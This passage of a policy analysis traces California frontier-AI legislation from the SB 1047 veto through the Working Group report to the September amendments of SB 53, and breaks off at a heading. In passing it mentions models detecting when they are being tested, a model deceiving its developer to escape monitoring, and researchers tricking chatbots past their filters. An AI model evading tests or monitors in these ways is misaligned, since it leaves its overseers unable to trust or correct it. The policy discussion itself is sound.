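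Although Lofgren and Eshoo objected to other parts of the bill, they supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and called the new public reporting requirements a positive change that would make frontier AI more transparent. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the letter's signatories to pass the parts they liked at the federal level (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

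Wiener had already answered most of these points in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), his reply to a letter of Lofgren's own dated 7 August. He wrote that about thirty other AI bills were before the legislature, several of them on deepfakes and discrimination, so SB 1047 did not have to deal with every harm. NIST, the federal standards institute, had published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in July. If legislators waited until standards were completely clear, he argued, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all".

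Both sides had a point about standards. Courts have often applied "reasonable care" to new technologies, but this is easiest when they can refer to an established practice. In July 2024 Anthropic named four companies, including itself, that had adopted safety frameworks. Its own framework, the first in the industry, was less than a year old.

The eight members' opposition made it politically easier for others to oppose the bill. OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren in their letters. When Mission Local approached the signatories two years later, most declined to comment or did not reply. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna still thought federal regulation was better.

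### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic's position changed during the summer. On 23 July the company wrote that it did not support the bill "in its current form". It promised to support the bill if legislators adopted all of its proposed amendments, and said it might or might not if they adopted only some.

The proposal had three parts:

- Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it".
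- Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly against companies that failed to publish or implement a protocol or made false statements about it. The detailed amendments added an exception for imminent catastrophic risks.
- If a catastrophe occurred and a weak protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". A state agency with no experience of building models, it argued, might choose the wrong measures. Under a liability rule, a company that doubted the risks could decline to take precautions, but it would risk being held liable if harm resulted.

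Liability fully deters a company only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and its model causes $200 billion of damage. The company can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so liability gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Money also cannot compensate people who have died. These are the usual reasons governments regulate some dangers in advance, and they apply most strongly to the largest catastrophes.

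The legislature granted some of the requests. It abolished the proposed Frontier Model Division, removed the references to perjury and limited the penalties that could be imposed before harm occurred. It kept the audits, the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (Anthropic had asked for 15 days) and the duties of operators of computing clusters.

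In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". It did not ask him in the letter to sign the bill. ABC News overstated Anthropic's position when it reported that the company had called the bill crucial to preventing catastrophic misuse.

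Anthropic had asked the state not to prescribe the content of protocols, but it did not think publishing them would be enough. In its August letter, it warned that if a law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It recommended adding stronger incentives, such as liability, insurance rules or private regulators with a reason to prevent catastrophes.

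### The votes

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reproduces these totals from the official record. Fortune (2024) gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, while Wiener's press releases gave 49 to 15 for the Assembly and 29 to 9 for the Senate. The totals probably differ because members can add or change votes after the first count.

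In May the Senate had passed an earlier version, stricter in several respects, by 32 votes to 1. Opposition among senators therefore grew while the bill became milder, which suggests that the summer's campaign influenced them more than the amendments did.

Overriding the veto required two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes to meet that threshold, but its vote in the Assembly was six short. Overrides are very unusual in California, and the legislature did not override this veto.

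### Newsom's reasons

Newsom told the Los Angeles Times in September that SB 1047 was one of the rare bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and with those who thought California had no role in regulating dangers to national security. A "California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. OpenAI and the eight members of Congress got the veto they wanted, but Newsom did not accept their view that the subject should be left to the federal government. His position on this point left room for another state law, including a strict one.

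Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only large and expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He would have preferred to regulate systems according to their actual risks, whatever their size. A later law based on this reasoning would need a different threshold, such as a model's score on tests of dangerous abilities, or would at least need to add one for small models in risky fields.

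Somebody has to test a model before anyone knows its actual risks. If developers released 1,000 models in a year, five of them very large, and a thorough test cost $1 million, testing the five would cost $5 million and testing all of them would cost $1 billion. Small companies, which Newsom wanted to protect, would pay much of that $1 billion. Under SB 1047, a model's size determined whether its developer had to test it, and the results determined what the developer had to do next, so the bill was closer to a law based on actual risk than the veto message implied.

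Newsom was still right that the bill could miss dangerous models that were cheap to train. No state agency could have lowered the bill's cost threshold, so such a model would have stayed outside the law however strong the evidence of danger. The DeepSeek models that fell below SB 53's threshold a year later are the kind of case he had in mind. The legislature could have closed this gap by adding a power to designate particular models, while keeping the rest of the bill.

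Newsom also concluded from this gap that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Every partial safety law carries that danger, and he offered no evidence that it was greater here. The obvious remedies are to cover more models or to tell the public which ones the law leaves out. The objection also applies, perhaps with more force, to laws that require companies to publish safety plans, because people who hear that a company has complied with an AI safety law may assume that somebody has judged its plan to be good enough.

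Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A law that followed this reasoning would regulate the use of AI by hospitals, banks or employers, but not low-risk uses such as summarising restaurant reviews.

Regulating AI according to where it is used makes sense for many harms, since a biased model does more damage in a hiring department than in a game. But the setting matters much less for the harms in SB 1047. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it can do so for a user who gets past a restaurant service's filters, or for a thief who copies the weights before the company has sold anything. The bill placed its duties on the model because the model has the dangerous ability. Most of the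 work, such as testing the model and securing its weights, would have been the same however many basic functions the company later built on it.

Lastly, Newsom wanted more evidence. He wrote that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. Lofgren praised the decision the same day and repeated that rules should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). This reason would imply a review by experts, then a law whose thresholds officials could revise as the evidence changed. Newsom began the review at once by enlisting leaders in the field to advise the state.

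The evidence was thin in September 2024, but Newsom did not say how much would be enough. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Companies held much of the best evidence. SB 1047 would have produced more by requiring developers to record their tests and report incidents, so the veto delayed the data Newsom asked for. Anthropic had warned in August that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. About twenty months later, it judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release.

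### Too little and too much

Wiener replied on the day of the veto in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He summarised the governor's criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and that the risks were urgent but the state must move with caution. He said that leading AI researchers had helped to write the bill and that it was "patently absurd" to imply that it lacked a basis in evidence. He also complained that the governor's office had not offered these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

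Newsom could consistently object that SB 1047 was both too broad and too narrow. Suppose a city worried about explosives bans every lorry over ten tonnes from a bridge. The rule is too broad because it stops a heavy load of bricks, and too narrow because it lets through a van full of dynamite. A critic who makes both objections is asking the city to check the cargo instead of the weight. This is the best defence of the veto message, and it works against any law that uses size as its only measure of danger.

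The argument works less well against SB 1047, because the bill would not have banned large models that had no dangerous abilities. A developer could have released such a model after meeting requirements for a safety protocol, tests and a yearly audit. Those duties would have cost money, but Anthropic, which would have had to pay for them, thought the burden feasible. Newsom did not estimate the burden or compare it with the harm that the bill might prevent. Wiener's complaint about timing is also hard to answer, because amendments could have reduced most of the defects that the veto message identified.

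### How far disclosure follows from the veto

Newsom wrote in his veto message that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that severe consequences for bad actors should be "clear and enforceable". He did not propose that developers write their own safety standards, or that the state only require disclosure. Read literally, the message pointed to a binding law with a wider or more flexible scope than SB 1047's.

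SB 53 addressed few of Newsom's specific objections. It kept a threshold of 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it does even less about the small specialised models that worried him. It also does not distinguish between high-risk and basic uses. Only his call for evidence leads naturally to disclosure, because a state that does not know enough to set standards can begin by requiring companies to report what they know. Disclosure would still be a first stage, and the state would need a plan for using what it learned.

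SB 53 matches Anthropic's July letter much more closely. It broadly follows the letter's first two parts, which were a published protocol whose content is up to the company, and enforcement against companies that break or misrepresent their protocols. It omits the third part, liability for a catastrophe that a weak protocol helped to cause. Public reporting was also among the few things in SB 1047 that Lofgren and Eshoo had praised, so it was a natural place to look for a compromise. In 2025 Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a response to the Working Group's report and as a way to put the companies' voluntary commitments into law. When Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, it also cited the Working Group, along with the lessons of SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025).

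The veto made disclosure more likely mainly because it showed what the governor would not sign. Someone who accepted all of Newsom's reasons for rejecting SB 1047 would still have needed a separate argument for letting the companies decide how much safety was enough.

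## The Working Group report and its "trust but verify" approach

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to help the state decide what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had created the AI project ImageNet and had been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Jennifer Tour Chayes was dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom asked them for "workable guardrails" and an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024).

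The three became co-leads of the Working Group. Their *Update from the Co-Leads* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024) planned a draft in early 2025, followed by public comment and a final report by summer for the governor and legislature to consider. The group could only advise, and its members wrote as individual scholars, not for their institutions.

### Authors, comments and changes

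*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* has 23 named contributors. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie, who later wrote the analysis of SB 53 with Phillips-Robins. Every contributor's listed affiliation is a university or Carnegie, although Anthropic has described the group as "academics and industry experts". The 24 outside reviewers of the draft were mostly academics too. They included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had signed the professors' letter in favour of SB 1047.

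The draft appeared on 18 March 2025, and *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) invited anyone to comment. People had three weeks to respond, and the group received more than 60 submissions, with academia, industry and civil society each contributing at least a quarter. The feedback form had five open questions, all optional, and none directly addressed who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Several organisations published their own comments, but the group did not publish or attribute the replies, so it is hard to trace a change in the text to a particular comment.

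The final version of 17 June kept the draft's structure and most of its positions. The group made these main changes:

- It added new evidence of danger. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and in May Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- It discussed the risk that compulsory disclosure might violate the constitutional right to free speech.
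- It considered whistleblower protection for people who are not employees, and the risks of models that companies use only internally.
- It put more emphasis on defining reportable incidents narrowly at first.
- It criticised thresholds based only on computing power more strongly.
- It said more about how state rules relate to federal ones.

The last point had become urgent by June because Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Newsom used the report's release to argue against the ban in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

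### Acting while experts disagree

The group took its account of AI's abilities and risks largely from the *International AI Safety Report*. It did not produce its own forecast, though the term "trajectory analysis" might suggest one. It acknowledged that experts interpret the same evidence very differently. Some thought AI-enabled biological attacks or a loss of control were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

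The group therefore asked what a state should do while experts disagree. Its argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is roughly as follows. Evidence includes more than past harm. For example, nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Early choices about a technology tend to last, so waiting has a downside. The companies hold much of the best evidence and have commercial reasons not to share all of it. The state should therefore begin with rules that bring evidence to light, then use that evidence to write better rules. A month before the draft report, Casper and colleagues had similarly argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and deliberate about AI risks.

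The approach is attractive because both sides of the expert dispute can accept it. If the risks are small, disclosure is a small burden and helps to show this, and if they are large, the state learns so earlier. Its weakness is delay, since a legislature that spends two years collecting disclosures and another year writing a law will be too late if the experts with the shortest forecasts are right. The group recognised the problem in general terms, writing that the opportunity to regulate "may not remain open indefinitely", but it set no date by which the state should move from collecting evidence to acting on it.

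### The historical cases

The first case is the internet, whose designers built its early protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. There were early warnings, including a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet became a commercial network it was too late to redesign its basic protocols. The group concluded that safety belongs in early designs, and that courts will regulate piecemeal if legislators do nothing. The case shows that early choices persist. It is less clear that regulators in the 1970s could have made better ones, since the same open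 design also produced the internet's benefits.

Tobacco illustrates what happens when companies know more than the public. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, but the manufacturers, whose own research confirmed the danger, paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous", and weak federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts. The concealment eventually cost the companies an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years, through a 1998 settlement. The group concluded that transparency is necessary but insufficient, because a company can distort even published evidence, and that its claims need independent checks.

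The group bases its main argument for outside assessment on the energy industry. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide in the air could rise 25% by 2000, and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's projections of warming later proved 63–83% accurate. In public, both organisations played down the danger. The group argued that independent assessors could have given governments the evidence while action was still inexpensive. It also concluded from this case that simulations can justify action before harm occurs, as safety tests of AI models might.

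Some commenters objected that AI companies, unlike tobacco and oil companies, publish safety policies and test results. The group replied that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies, and that "only time" would show whether their public commitments led to real accountability. That reply seems fair, since the argument depends only on a company knowing more than outsiders and profiting from reassuring them.

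The report's three shorter cases show that clear rules can work alongside a healthy industry. Agencies evaluate pesticides through toxicity studies, re-examine them as knowledge improves, and allow exemptions in emergencies, and California's farms still earned $59.4 billion in 2023. Building codes limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, yet the group notes that homes still get built every day. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition.

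The state evaluates the pesticide, sets the height of the stair and requires the seat belt, so none of these three successes is a disclosure rule. Under the approach the group proposed as a starting point for AI developers, California would have asked builders to publish their stair heights instead of setting them. The group could answer that building codes came from long trial and error, and that AI has had little of it. But that would make disclosure a step toward standards, and the three cases don't support stopping at disclosure.

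### What developers should disclose

The group named five areas in which it wanted developers to publish more. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers, as evidence of how little they already published.

| Area | What the public would learn | Average score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How the developer obtained it | 32% |
| Safety practices | Which risks the developer found, and what it did about them | 47% for risks, 31% for safeguards |
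| Security | How it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | None given |
| Tests before release | The results, and how long, how freely and for whose money outsiders tested | None given |
| Effects after release | Who uses the model and for what | 15% |

In its comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, noted that voluntary disclosure had improved, with the index's overall average rising from 37 to 58 points out of 100 between October 2023 and May 2024. It added that some companies had since begun to publish less under competitive pressure, and that more capable models would give them stronger reasons to do so. Anthropic noted in its own response that companies were not legally required to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", or to publish the tests they ran.

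The disclosures are supposed to help the government buy AI systems, write policy and decide where to use its limited enforcement staff. On policy, the group said that information about companies' safety practices would show whether the state had to do more to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Suppose five developers publish the threshold at which they treat a model as dangerous in biology, and four set it at doubling an amateur's success on a planning exercise while the fifth sets it at tripling. A legislature could then see what careful practice looks like and which developers fall short of it.

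That only works if the tests are comparable. If one company gives its volunteers two hours and another gives them two days, readers can learn little from the results about which model is more dangerous. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned about this and wanted enough detail for independent experts to repeat the tests, not just a label such as "medium risk".

The group "strongly" believed that the industry was not at the Pareto frontier, where a gain in one value, such as transparency, requires a sacrifice in another, such as security or trade secrets. Developers already produce much of the information for their own use, and rivals already know some of it. The group's view is plausible for a first round of disclosure, but it leaves out the effect that Coglianese and Lazer described, in which a firm searches less hard for problems when others may use the findings against it.

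Free-speech protections affect what a disclosure law can require. Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, so a requirement that a company list the tests it ran is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a requirement that it declare its own model unacceptably dangerous.

### Outside assessors and whistleblowers

Disclosure can reveal only what the developer knows. The group called third-party assessment "essential" because developers alone do not fully understand their models' risks. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for flaws, and they have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff and no contract with the company to protect. By that last standard, the yearly auditor in SB 1047 looks more like what the group called a second party, because the developer would have hired the auditor.

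Many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of testing that safety researchers do. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, to show that its filters fail, may lose their account or face legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for testing in the public interest. The Working Group supported the idea and compared it to the protections for people who look for security holes in software. It also wanted a way to share discoveries, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

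A safe harbour mainly protects people who test models the public can already use, and it would not give anyone access to an unreleased model. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the draft had left out third-party assessment before release. In the final version, the group suggested that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutes for standardised tests, but it still did not propose requiring developers to let outsiders test models before release.

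Whistleblowers can report what neither a published document nor an outside test would reveal. The group supported legal protection for them and set out choices about whether to cover contractors, which topics to cover, and where people should report. It observed that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and said legislators "may consider" protecting reports of such conduct. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) had asked for firmer protection that would cover reports of risks to public safety even where nobody had broken a law or a company policy. SB 1047 would have given similar protection to reports of the gravest risks.

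### Reporting harm after release

The group also proposed a state system for reporting adverse events, modeled on those for aircraft incidents and reactions to vaccines. Legislators would have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must report, and who may read the reports. The group recommended starting with a narrow list of harms, because an agency that receives too many trivial reports will miss the serious ones. Officials would then review the reports regularly and widen the list, much as California has repeatedly amended its data breach law. Developers would have to report, while users could choose to.

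The group warned that reporting works best for dangers that companies and regulators both want to fix, and that even compulsory reporting systems in medicine miss many events. A developer has more reason to report an attack by foreign hackers than to report that its own staff ignored an alarm. An agency also needs people to read the reports, and the group cited an estimate that a federal system for reporting cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years.

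The group suggested that a developer might earn an exemption from compulsory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This fits poorly with the group's other suggestions, because the purpose of collecting reports after release is to catch what tests miss. The group itself described evidence that models can often detect when somebody is testing them, so a good result before release is a poor reason to exempt a developer from reporting afterwards.

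### Choosing which developers to cover

The group distinguished four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (its staff or revenue), the resources used in training (usually computing power), the model (its score on a test of dangerous abilities) and the model's impact (how many people use it, and for what). The right measure depends on the law's purpose. Exempting firms with few staff makes sense if the aim is to spare start-ups, but a test of hacking ability is better for preventing cyberattacks.

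A duty to secure a model's weights during training cannot depend on its test scores or number of users, because the developer learns the scores only after training and the number of users later still. Outsiders should also be able to check the measurement that determines whether a law covers a developer. The Working Group cited an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which led to "widespread null compliance."

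The group's conclusions partly supported Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. The group wrote that computing power predicts risk poorly and that lawmakers should not use it alone. It works better as an inexpensive first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, described computing thresholds more favorably, writing that they "may be the 'most attractive option'" for policymakers. The group had said this only when comparing them with other measures of cost.

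The group was even more sceptical of general measures of company size, because a small firm can build a powerful model, as DeepSeek had shown, and a huge firm may only be experimenting with AI. The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 comes close to what the group advised against. The group preferred tests of risk and measures of impact in principle, but admitted that nobody had yet agreed which tests to trust. It also said officials should be able to replace whatever measure is chosen, not merely adjust the number. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a default threshold of 10^25 operations, but regulators may also consider a model's abilities or its number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models below the threshold.

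### What "trust" and "verify" cover

"Trust but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote about arms control with the Soviet Union. In an arms treaty, two governments agree on a limit and then inspect each other's compliance. The Working Group used the phrase for a looser arrangement, in which the state would rely on developers' knowledge of their own models and outsiders would check what the developers said. The group did not specify a limit or say who should set one.

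The approach would still trust developers to run most of the tests, choose the safeguards and decide when a model is ready. The table lists the ways outsiders could check them and how strongly the group supports each.

| Mechanism | What it could reveal | The group's support |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory public disclosure | Gaps between companies, or between a company's promises and its conduct | Firm |
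| Third-party assessment | Risks that the developer missed or understated | Firm in principle, but with no duty on developers to admit assessors |
| Safe harbour for researchers | Flaws in models that the public can use | Firm, without legal detail |
| Shared channels for reporting flaws | Whether a flaw affects other companies' models | Firm on the need, silent on who would run them |
| Whistleblower protection | Facts that the company left out | Firm in general, tentative for conduct that breaks no law, undecided on contractors |
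| Adverse-event reports | Harm that tests did not predict | Firm on having a system, more tentative on its design |
| Confidential disclosure to an agency or certified auditor | Details too sensitive to publish | Tentative: it "may be appropriate" |
| Standardised tests using federal expertise | Whether independent results match the company's | Tentative: states "could" do this |

Support is strongest for publishing information and protecting whistleblowers, and weakest for letting officials or auditors inside companies.

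Checking a company's claims also doesn't show whether it has promised enough. If an outside team repeated the imaginary developer's biology test and got the same result, that would confirm only that the developer had told the truth and followed its framework. Nobody in the scheme would have the authority to require a threshold stricter than "three times."

Some of the group's language suggests that it was content with disclosure alone, such as its hope that industry-led frameworks "may offer a pathway for industry consensus" on which risks to measure. More of it suggests that the group expected rules to follow. It described transparency as an instrument, said it was "often insufficient", and wanted a concrete plan for basing future decisions on the disclosed information. The second reading fits the argument better, since collecting evidence has little point if nobody intends to use it to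 write rules. The group also called its principles a "package", so a legislature that adopted the disclosure duties without outside assessment would be trusting developers more than the report advised.

### Critics of the draft

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, argued in its *Feedback on the Draft Report* that the draft had neglected the benefits of open models and had not shown why California needed new rules when existing laws might be enough. Like Newsom in his veto message, the group also argued that much of the risk depends on where people use a model.

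The final version partly addressed this criticism. The group expanded its discussion of openness, noted that developers of open models had been more transparent on average, and said that agencies could deal with many harms under existing powers. It still supported new disclosure duties, and it had the better argument on this point, because an agency cannot apply existing law to a danger it has no way of learning about.

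Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see, and risked slowing bills addressing well-documented harms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted specific proposals about what companies should do. The Working Group replies that laws that produce evidence are a form of action. This answers the criticism about waiting but not the request for specifics, since the final report contained no statutory language or minimum safety standard.

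The Center for Democracy & Technology feared "transparency-washing", in which companies publish token documents that place no burden on them and use up the political will for stronger rules. The Working Group acknowledged this risk and said disclosure should be "purposeful, actionable, and outcome-focused". It expected journalists, researchers and officials to use the published information to hold companies accountable. They can embarrass a company, but Anthropic had warned in August 2024 that public disapproval was too weak an incentive.

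The lawyers Weil and Arnold (2025) objected that the draft report treated insurance as a way to make companies bear the cost of accidents without mentioning liability. A company that would owe nothing after a disaster has little reason to insure against one. The final version still mentions insurance, in a parenthesis, without saying that it depends on liability. The group did clarify that its safe harbour was for researchers, not AI companies, which removed one possible threat to liability.

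The Greenlining Institute (2025), which works for racial and economic equity, wrote that expert assessors "are not enough", and that affected communities should help to design and evaluate AI systems, report problems to the state and have their own right to sue. The Working Group agreed that users should be able to report harm, but it did not propose consulting communities or giving them a right to sue. Under its proposals, the public could have read companies' disclosures but would have gained no formal role in deciding how much risk to accept.

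The group said it did not argue "for or against any particular piece of legislation", but politicians and companies could still cite the report in favour of a bill. Wiener praised the draft report on the day it appeared and said he was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53, then a much narrower bill. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) said the law "builds on recommendations" from the report.

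## How SB 53 was drafted and narrowed in 2025

For the first half of 2025, SB 53 was a small bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Both ideas came from SB 1047, and even that bill's opponents, such as Lofgren and Eshoo, had liked them. The Senate passed this version 37–0 on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy. Wiener had not yet added disclosure duties, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for them.

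### The July version

Senator Scott Wiener added those duties on 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group's final report. At the start of July, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws, so federal law was less likely to override a new state law. In a 9 July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener said he had based the new text on the report's "trust, but verify" approach. The bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk assessments, and to report serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. He also called the bill "a work in progress".

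This version of the bill required no outside check on developers and left the size of the penalties blank. On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an outside check and penalty amounts, with Wiener's agreement. Its analysis compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and concluded that the bill's aims would "necessarily require third-party verification".

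From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it had substantially complied with its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The Attorney General would have received a high-level summary. Commenters on the Working Group's draft had warned that AI auditing was an immature field. The committee replied that four years' notice would give the field time to grow, and that encouraging useful new markets is part of a government's job.

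The audit would have been narrower than the one in SB 1047, which also covered reasonable care. The auditor would have checked only whether a developer kept its own commitments, even if those commitments were too weak.

Under the committee's version, developers would also have had to tell the state within 15 days when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds, even if no one had used the new ability to do harm.

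### What the September version removed

Legislators amended the bill again on 2 and 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts in a second analysis and said they were meant "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the September text with the committee's July version. The fourth column shows which half of "trust but verify" each change affected. The coalition in the last column is CalChamber and allied technology trade associations.

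| Subject | July | September | Half affected | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Verify | Not recorded |
| Revenue at which full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million | Trust: more companies need no published framework | Not recorded |
| Changes to coverage | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Trust: officials cannot extend the duties themselves | The coalition |
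| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Verify: a broken promise costs less | Not recorded |
| Reportable incidents | Some without any harm | Mostly after death or injury | Verify | The coalition, in general terms |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Certain employees | Verify | The coalition, in part |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state | Verify: the state can still check, but the public cannot | The coalition wanted less detail published, but did not single these out |

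None of the letter writers in either analysis asks for the audits to be removed. The trade associations wrote their July letter about a version of the bill that did not yet contain the audits, and the audits had been removed by the time they wrote again in September. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, written for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. That account fits the committee's explanation but does not identify who wanted which cut.

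The loss of protection for contractors is easier to trace. The coalition's letter objected to defining contractors as "employees", which might confuse their status under other laws. It suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both groups. Legislators instead left contractors out altogether. The committee pointed out that this removed protection from auditors and from red-teamers, the specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses. These are some of the people most likely to know that a company's published account is wrong.

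The coalition had a better case on the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered. It argued that this decision belonged to the legislature and that the Attorney General's office lacked expertise in AI. Elected legislators do have the stronger claim to decide whom a law binds. But removing the power means that the state must pass a new statute whenever the definition goes out of date, and the Working Group had wanted thresholds that officials could revise quickly.

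Legislators moved away from the coalition's stated position when they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The coalition's letters argued for rules based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and quoted the Working Group's warning about small companies such as DeepSeek. The committee had taken the $100 million figure from a proposal Anthropic published in July, and raising it made size matter more. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have had to publish a full protocol under the July version, but not under the September version. However, the July version exempted a developer with $50 million entirely, while the September version requires a short report on each new model, as well as incident reports, from any company that trains a frontier model.

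The September text also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million but raised the maximum for minor violations. In July the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. The first such violation would have cost up to $1 million, and a harmless accidental one up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first mistake. The September text replaced this scale with a single maximum of $1 million, made the amount depend on severity, and dropped the 30 days. The trade associations complained that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million. For the worst offenders the new limit is very low, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with full duties.

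The change to incident reporting could matter most in an emergency. If foreign hackers copied the weights of a model that can help amateurs make a pathogen, the July version would have given the developer 15 days to tell the state. Under the September version, the developer must report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, when a warning is much less useful. Developers must still report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even before anyone is hurt, but only if its behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The September version also dropped the duty to report that a model had newly crossed a danger threshold.

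Legislators also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk in two ways the coalition had sought. The July version covered models that could "assist in a cyberattack", while the September version counts cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The July version also counted the total damage from a connected series of events toward the $1 billion threshold, but the September version requires a single incident to reach it. Under the July rule, if a model helped criminals attack twenty hospitals at a cost of $60 million each, the combined damage would have passed the threshold.

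The bill also came to require less detail in published reports. The July version required a developer to explain why it had decided to release a model, how much access outside testers had received, whether they were independent and what the company had forbidden them to disclose. The September version required it to summarise its risk assessments and state the extent to which outsiders had taken part. The coalition had asked for high-level summaries, and had compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting a plan of its cameras online. That comparison supports keeping security details private but gives little reason to withhold whether a tester was independent.

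The July version required developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a protocol. The September version made the bill firmer by adding an express duty to comply with the protocol, along with a yearly review. Without the express duty, a company could have argued that it had implemented its protocol in general and that a particular lapse broke no law.

### Supporters and opponents in September

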